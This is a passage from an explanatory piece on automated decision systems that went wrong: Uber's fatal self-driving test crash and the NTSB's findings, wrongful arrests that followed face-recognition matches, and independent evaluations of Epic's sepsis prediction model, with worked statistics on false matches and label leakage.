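Uber's engineers designed the rules for responding to the classifier's labels, including what the software did with an object's history when its label changed and how hard the car could brake. They could have worked out what the car would do if the label kept changing while someone walked into its path, even without knowing why the classifier confused a woman and a bicycle with a vehicle.

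Human supervision also failed, separately from the software. Uber counted on the operator to make up for the software's limitations, but had no reliable way to tell whether she was watching. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg despite the software's flaws, and better software might have done so on its own.

### The Board's findings

The NTSB, which investigates causes and does not assign legal blame, concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head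 of operations was also responsible for managing safety, but had no experience in it.

The Board also named Herzberg's actions as a contributing factor. She crossed about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk, in an area with signs against crossing, and state law required her to give way. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to strongly indicate impairment, and the Board concluded that this had "possibly" affected her perception and judgment. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

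The remaining contributing factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, as long as someone was in the car. According to IEEE Spectrum, the state's self-driving oversight committee met only twice, and the authorities collected no safety information from the companies. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

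The Board also criticised federal regulators, though not in its statement of causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, had asked developers to publish assessments of their own safety. Publication was voluntary, and NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

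The Board's finding puts the operator first, which is reasonable as a statement of cause because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. But the Board also cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and Uber had built its safety case around someone doing that job alone.

### What became of the recommendations

The Board made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the safety assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. It asked Arizona to require an application before testing and to have experts review it, and it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, told other developers, "You do not have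 to have the crash first," as Transport Topics reported, and urged them to set up such systems too.

Uber had resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put two people in each car, left Volvo's collision system on and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It did not expect to finish its safety management system until 2024. Another developer bought Uber's self-driving unit before then, and the NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

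Some states acted after the crash. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that it had strongly influenced their July 2018 guidance. Under that guidance, a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second person in the car or extra training for a single operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. The Arizona Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2021) added a chapter on autonomous vehicles to the state's motor vehicle law in March 2021.

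NHTSA declined to make the assessments compulsory. In a letter to the Board, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers did not agree on how to judge safety from such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to make progress. The first point has some merit, because the Board accepted that nobody had a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But a regulator does not need such a measure to ask whether a company checks that its operators are watching the road. The Board called for compulsory information again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (NTSB, 2021). In mid-2026, NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open.

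### US oversight in 2026

In 2019, the Board described a division of work in which NHTSA is responsible for vehicles and the states are responsible for drivers. This division fits badly when software does the driving, and some vehicles now have nobody in the driver's seat. Federal policy in 2026 is to speed up the use of automated vehicles while working on rules for how they should behave. In June, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described a federal plan to expand the limited use of automated vehicles, including trucks.

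The safety rules are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA eventually hopes to have objective, repeatable tests of specific driving skills, but it plans first to ask for public comment on how to assess them. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the department has urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police cars, fire engines and ambulances.

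The government has also proposed delaying a rule on the kind of safeguard that Uber switched off. A 2024 regulation requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, with tests at up to 45 mph, by September 2029. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency's head said the technology had not advanced as much as expected and carmakers needed time to make it reliable (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and found it especially confusing because the same department is fast-tracking autonomous vehicles that depend on automatic braking.

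## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police who search for a face in a database usually have weeks to check the result, while the operator in Tempe had only a few seconds to correct the software. Yet according to the Maryland branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), police in most of the known American wrongful arrests had been warned that a match is only a lead. Some had looked for no other evidence. Others thought they had confirmed the match, but their second piece of evidence depended on the match itself.

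### From a camera still to a ranked list

A phone that unlocks by face recognition compares the user's face with one stored face. Police with a picture of an unknown suspect need a one-to-many search, which compares that picture with every photo in a database called the gallery.

An officer starts by choosing the probe image, often a still from a security camera. As in voice matching, the software reduces the face to a list of numbers, called a template. It compares the probe's template with the template of each gallery photo, gives each pair a similarity score and sorts the gallery by score. The officer sees the top of the list, or in some systems only the entries that score above a cut-off.

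Face recognition software ranks gallery photos by their similarity to the probe image, so if the gallery has no photo of the culprit, someone else comes first. A similarity cut-off can leave the list empty, but only if no photo in the gallery meets it.

The number of false matches grows with the gallery. If two photos of different people score above the cut-off with probability f (the false match rate), and the gallery holds N photos of people other than the culprit, then

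expected false matches = N × f

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Photos in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Police want a large gallery of photos to search because it is more likely to include the culprit, but a large gallery is also more likely to include a stranger who looks very much like him.

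### What a 93% match means

Some software shows the similarity score as a percentage. A "93% match" means two templates scored 93 on a scale the developer chose, and another company's software might give the same two photos a 70. The chance that the photos show the same person also depends on how many other people would score as high and on whether the culprit is in the gallery.

Suppose police run 100 searches on the gallery of ten million. The culprit is in it half the time, and the software always finds him when he is. The searches return 50 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the matches are correct, however high their scores. (The first name on each list will be right more often than that, because true matches tend to score higher, but a blurred probe image shrinks this advantage.)

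Raising the cut-off reduces false matches but also misses more culprits. If the false match rate falls to one in ten million, the 100 searches return only 100 false matches. If the stricter cut-off also misses 20 of the 50 culprits, the share of correct matches rises to 23%, but police have 30 good leads instead of 50. Detectives will notice that more searches return no match, but they won't notice that there are 900 fewer false matches unless someone has been counting them.

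### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was poorly lit, the man's hat hid part of his face, and he never looked straight at the camera. A detective submitted a still from the video for a face recognition search, which returned Robert Williams as a possible match. On 9 January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and they held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, when the theft happened. This is Williams's account, from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The city later settled without admitting liability.

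The search had matched the thief to the photo on Williams's expired driving licence but had not returned the photo on his current one. If both photos were in the gallery, this should have made the detective more doubtful. Police also believed the same man had stolen from other shops, and they had a number plate from those thefts that had no connection to Williams.

The detective, Donald Bussa, put Williams's current licence photo with five others and showed them to a security consultant who worked for Shinola. She had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the video. Police had told her that the lead came from face recognition. She picked Williams with a still from the video in front of her and Bussa standing a few feet away. She had only repeated the software's comparison by eye, much as the ETS listeners replayed recordings that the voice matching had already paired. Bussa's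 warrant request did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person.

James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, called this "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He also said that if police used the technology by itself to identify someone, it would get the wrong person 96% of the time. That figure is close to the result of the 100 imaginary searches above, even though the software in those searches worked perfectly whenever the culprit was in the gallery.

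### Robert Dillon and the witnesses who picked him

The consultant in Detroit was not a witness, but in Robert Dillon's case police had people who had seen the suspect. In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through the statewide face recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. Dillon is a crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. When an investigator phoned him that December, he said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, but police arrested him eight months later.

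The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that police left out two pieces of evidence when they asked for the warrant. A McDonald's employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lives five hours away. Police had also searched automatic number plate reader records and did not find Dillon's car near the restaurant around the time of the incident. The plate search proves little, since he could have come in another car, but the employee's remark was strong evidence that police had the wrong man.

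Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices, asking for damages and new rules on face recognition. Police reject the claim that they relied on the software alone. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, two witnesses picked Dillon's photo from a group of similar ones. (The ACLU mentions only one.)

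The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has made at least one other such mistake. Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that a wrongful arrest cost a 38-year-old man $45,000.

### Why a lookalike spoils a line-up

Line-ups work best when police suspect someone for a reason other than his looks, such as his car being parked near the crime scene. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up, and a witness will rarely choose him. But a face search picks out a suspect because he looks like the culprit. If that suspect is innocent, the witness sees a lookalike among people who resemble the culprit less, and even a careful witness with a good memory may choose him.

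Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. When a witness picks the suspect, the odds that he is guilty change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(witness picks him if guilty) / P(witness picks him if innocent)

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, an innocent man whose car was outside 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six for a suspect whose car was outside, but by only 1.2 for a lookalike. The table starts from odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of guilt, which is about right for one name on a list of ten false matches and one true one.

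| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the line-up | Chance of guilt after the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|
| For a reason unrelated to his looks | 9% | 38% |
| By face search | 9% | 11% |

A second witness doesn't help much either, because the same resemblance can mislead both. Police could fill the line-up with people who look just as much like the culprit, but they would have to find several more lookalikes.

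### Detroit's new rules

White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The settlement also changed how the city's police may use a match. The new rules accompany the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

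Police may no longer arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA, and an independent reason to hold the line-up. Only an eyewitness may view it, the officer running it must not know which photo shows the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. The line-up must not include a photo that came from the search. This last rule does the least to prevent wrongful arrests, because an innocent lookalike will still resemble the culprit in a different photo. Requiring other evidence helps more because the case no longer rests on resemblance.

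Police may run a face recognition search only when investigating a home invasion or one of four violent crimes, so they could not run one over shoplifted watches today. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. They must report any flaws in the probe image, when the matched photo was taken and how many other photos of the same person are in the database. That count might have drawn attention to Williams's two licences. They must also warn that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photo in the database.

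Courts may accept less than Detroit's rules now require. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Police had put her photo in a line-up after a face search, and the victim had picked her. She spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, and her lawyer planned to appeal. The judge said the officer did not immediately know of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice (Insurance Journal, 2025). The judge had to decide whether the officer had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe she had committed a crime. Probable cause requires far less than proof, and a victim's identification can count towards it even if it adds little statistical evidence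 to the face match.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

Better line-up rules would not have helped Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, because the search that led to her used the wrong kind of picture. In spring 2025 a woman was defrauding banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had a fake ID used in one of the frauds. They ran the photo on it through software from Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photos taken from the internet, and it returned Lipps as a possible match. (At a false match rate of one in a million, every billion photos would add about 1,000 false matches, so a search on this scale needs a far stricter cut-off.)

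West Fargo passed the result to Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched the surveillance photos of the woman herself. The chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match to the ID photo could therefore have led police to the wrong woman. The accused students in Britain had the same problem when nobody could show whose recording was in their file.

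Police arrested Lipps at her home on 14 July 2025. Her lawyer in Fargo eventually obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, after more than five months. She said she had never been to North Dakota before police took her there. Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo police mentioned further steps "independent of AI", but that it remained unclear what other evidence had tied Lipps to the crimes. West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody because they did not think they had enough evidence.

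Other factors besides the match lengthened her time in jail. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her complaint, she spent the first months in Tennessee, partly while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Then a court in North Dakota set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. Her lawyers have seen an email sent to North Dakota officials on the day of her arrest, notifying them of it. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone it wanted was in custody.

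By the time Lipps got out, she had lost her home and her car. She is suing Fargo and the detective who requested the warrant, seeking $10 million. She alleges in her complaint that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video, who had a different build, different features and different tattoos. If that is right, an officer could have ruled her out by comparing two pictures. Fargo has since banned its detectives from using other police departments' face recognition. But prosecutors dismissed the charges in a way that lets them file again. In September 2026, Ratanpal (2026) quoted Lipps's lawyer in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* as saying that the authorities had still not formally cleared her.

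### What accuracy tests measure

These cases cannot show how often the software makes mistakes, because successful searches rarely lead to lawsuits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. It runs them on large collections of photos of people whose identities it already knows, so it can count false matches and missed matches.

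The ACLU's complaint in the Williams case quotes NIST's best-known findings on race, from 2019: false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans, and the rates differed between countries by a factor of 100. If the false match rate is ten times as high for one group, a police search for a suspect from that group will wrongly return ten times as many of its members from the same gallery.

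Detroit and the Michigan State Police bought their search software from DataWorks, which lets customers run other companies' algorithms and recommended two suppliers, Rank One Computing and NEC. According to the complaint, both algorithms that Rank One had submitted to NIST misidentified Black people far more often than white people. NEC had not submitted any to that part of the test. So a police department could follow its vendor's advice and still not know how often its algorithm wrongly matched Black people.

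Algorithms have improved since then. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* cites very low demographic differences in the latest benchmarks. The ACLU says in its account of Dillon's lawsuit that tests have repeatedly found more false matches among people of colour, women, the old and the young. These claims can both be true, because the best current algorithm may be much fairer than the one a particular police department uses. Biometric Update adds that smaller differences would not make a match sufficient grounds for an arrest. An algorithm with equal error rates for every group can still return ten innocent people when it searches a gallery of ten million.

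The 2019 study also used only high-quality photographs, according to the complaint, whereas the picture of the Shinola thief was dark and partly hidden. A good result on clear photos is a poor guide to the same algorithm's accuracy on stills from a shop camera. Such a result also does not cover what the police do with the list. A test of the whole process would start with real camera footage of people whose identity the testers knew, leave some of those people out of the gallery, and count how often officers named an innocent person.

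### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let a lawsuit go ahead against a detective accused of relying only on a face recognition match. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had gone to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

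The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law, and argued that Osorio's account, even if true, showed no such violation. The judge refused him immunity for now, seeing "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Nobody has yet proved what Kilmer did, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

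The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Osorio says there was none, whereas in Woodruff's case the police had the victim's identification. A detective who follows a match with a line-up could argue that this meets the Kentucky standard, even though the line-up may have added almost no evidence.

### Matches as leads

Police have a reasonable case for using these searches. When a camera has filmed a stranger, detectives may have no other way to get a name, and a wrong name does little harm if they check it before acting. They have long followed up anonymous tips, many of which are wrong. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that an Ohio judge made the same comparison when he threw out evidence. He held that a match, like a tip from an unknown informant, could not justify a search warrant by itself. Prosecutors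 appealed. An informant may know something about the crime, however, while a match shows only that two faces look alike.

Simple checks were available in several of these cases. Bank records cleared Lipps, and asking where Williams had been that afternoon might have cleared him. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that such mistakes are overwhelmingly "a technology and people problem". The right policy is not enough. Florence, where Kilmer works, already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a match. Biometric Update reported that the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

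As of June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested because of a false match. That is a small number for a widely used technology, but it includes only cases that became public. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted. Williams's case was the first to become public, although the ACLU of Georgia lists two earlier arrests. One was Michael Oliver's in July 2019, also in Detroit, and he later sued the same detective.

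Nobody can weigh these arrests against the crimes that face searches have helped to solve, because police departments rarely publish how many of their leads were correct. Adams said there was little evidence that the new police technologies work, and that departments had to rely on "vendor promises". A department could count its searches, the names they produced, and how often independent evidence later confirmed or excluded the person named. Detroit's settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a search between February 2017 and August 2023. The auditors had to check whether police had independent evidence in each case, but the agreement did not require them to count how many leads were correct.

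## A hospital score for predicting sepsis

Police rarely learn how many of their face matches were right, but researchers can use hospital records to compare the patients a warning score flagged with those who developed sepsis. Even so, hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone published an independent comparison.

In sepsis, the body's uncontrolled response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or leave for hospice care (Halamka and Cerrato, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, 2022). Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But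 the early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), said it can be really hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care.

### A score built into the patient record

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to keep patient records. It had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. In 2018 it released the sepsis model as part of that software, which already held the vital signs, test results and drug orders the model needed.

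The model is a logistic regression, like the one the Pittsburgh team preferred for pneumonia, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and the hospital picks the cut-off for an alert. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8.

By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. It said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and that accuracy figures were available on a customer website. Customers could therefore read the formula, but they had to rely on accuracy figures from Epic and a few health systems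 working with it.

### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test in 2021. They used the records of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The score's AUC was 0.63.

A patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one who did not. The Michigan hospitalisations make about 92 million pairs of one case with sepsis and one without. The score puts about 58 million of them in the right order, and tossing a coin would get about 46 million. The University of Michigan's summary, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describes this as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which is easy to misread as being right about 63% of patients.

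Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen a cut-off of 6, which gave these counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Even if staff had checked each patient only at the first alert, they would have had to check eight patients to find one case.

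Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model identified 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians missed, but 183 is 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

### Whose definition of sepsis?

Singh gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and his own. Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, so the label was late whenever clinicians recognised sepsis late. Singh said Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was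 recognized by clinicians".

The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to those of two federal health agencies. Part of it also relied on diagnosis codes, but counted them only when the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Michigan's patients also differed from the ones Epic had used, and nobody has worked out how much of the gap each cause explains.

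### Copying the doctor's suspicion

The 2021 test counted scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. By then a doctor may have been worried for hours and ordered a blood culture, and that order would be in the records the model used. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model without such information. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They first used the highest score from each stay, then the highest score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then the highest score before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

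| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the alerts were right only as often as a nurse picking patients at random would have been, because about 5% of all patients had sepsis.

Researchers call this problem label leakage, which happens when an input reveals the answer because someone has already worked it out. Antibiotics were one of the Epic model's inputs, and in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues left out scores from after doctors ordered a blood culture, which they may do when they strongly suspect sepsis. Leaving out scores from after an order for fluids made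 almost no difference. The start of treatment made the model seem better at predicting sepsis than it was, much as good treatment made asthma look safe in the pneumonia records.

The model also has less data earlier in a stay, which could explain part of the fall. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. So Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and relied mainly on vital signs, nursing scores, age and medical history. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with that model having relied on the doctors, but more than half of its fall might have happened anyway.

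Using the highest score from each stay may also have lowered both models' measured performance. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score. This could help explain why one model did slightly worse than chance.

### Sicker patients, worse predictions

A later study compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. They thought such models might be most useful at hospitals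 whose patients are less severely ill, though those hospitals may also have less sepsis to find.

A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. Anand Habib and two colleagues had argued for local testing in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the 2021 study. They wanted health systems to employ data scientists who could check a model on their own patients, just as clinicians adapt national guidelines to local needs. They also warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models on their own.

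### Epic's reply

Epic objected in 2021 that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. It said that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher cut-off, with fewer false alarms, and that a hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also said that if the hospital had used the model in real time, it would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed.

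Epic is right that a cut-off should suit the people who receive the alerts. But the cut-off of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher one would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds missed at 6. The choice of cut-off doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't explain why Michigan got 0.63 and Epic at least 0.76. An alert would have helped any of the 183 patients only if somebody had noticed it among the other 6,788 and acted in time.

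### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems from 2023 to 2025. They set the cut-off at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

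| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors acted | Cut-off needed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every health system. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version kept nearly all its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. It typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

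The cut-offs vary so much that no hospital could safely borrow another's. Emory's 37 would miss many more cases in Michigan, and Michigan's 14 would bury Emory in alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan that was 30% of the sepsis cases, and catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of them all. (Those patients were already septic within an hour of arriving, so there was little time to warn anyone.)

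Some of the high AUCs come from easy comparisons. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Two-thirds of them had visited an emergency department and gone home, and ranking a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, and a ward nurse has to choose among patients like these.

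Mass General Brigham did this test before deciding whether to use the model. The software scored patients for more than five months in 2024, but no clinician saw the scores, so they could not affect anyone's treatment or diagnosis. With a cut-off of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the overall AUC to 0.75, a bigger drop than at any of Wong and colleagues' four sites. The AUC also depended on how sepsis was defined. For the same patients and scores, it was 0.85 under one standard definition and 0.94 under another.

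In nearly all these figures, a case counts as caught if any score passes the cut-off before sepsis begins, even days before. But nurses get a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off were right. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

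Wong and colleagues labeled a patient septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as healthy. A warning could help these patients most, but if the model flagged one, the test recorded a false alarm. The label can also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the same definition. A model that flags sepsis four hours before the label can therefore still be slower than a good doctor.

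According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Do warnings save lives?

Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new version reduced deaths. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the old version in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used it.

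The best-known evidence in favour of sepsis warnings concerns another tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In 2022 Adams, Henry and colleagues published a prospective study of patient outcomes at several sites after hospitals began using it. Wong and colleagues note that TREWS has higher reported accuracy than Epic's new version, although a fair comparison would require testing both tools on the same patients.

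A study like this follows real care, so it can show whether doctors respond to alerts and how their patients fare. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to care with or without the alerts, so it is harder to say what caused any difference. If patients do better when their doctors respond quickly, earlier antibiotics may be the reason, but their sepsis may also have been easier to recognise, or their doctors less busy. Researchers can adjust for age and test results, but not for how busy a ward was if nobody recorded it. Comparing deaths before and after the alerts were introduced has a different weakness, because hospitals often improve other parts of sepsis care at the same time.

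Random assignment would deal with this, and it is feasible. In 2022 Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised test of a sepsis warning for doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department, which measured how soon patients received antibiotics. An effect on deaths is much harder to detect. About 10% of the septic patients at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied died in hospital. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis, nearly four times as many as those four systems recorded together.

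## Risk scores in criminal courts

Criminal risk scores learn from labels that depend on whom the police arrest, much as sepsis models learn from labels that depend on when doctors act. American courts use these scores to help decide whom to release before trial, whom to put on probation and how closely to supervise people after prison. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed in 1998.

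### What COMPAS predicts

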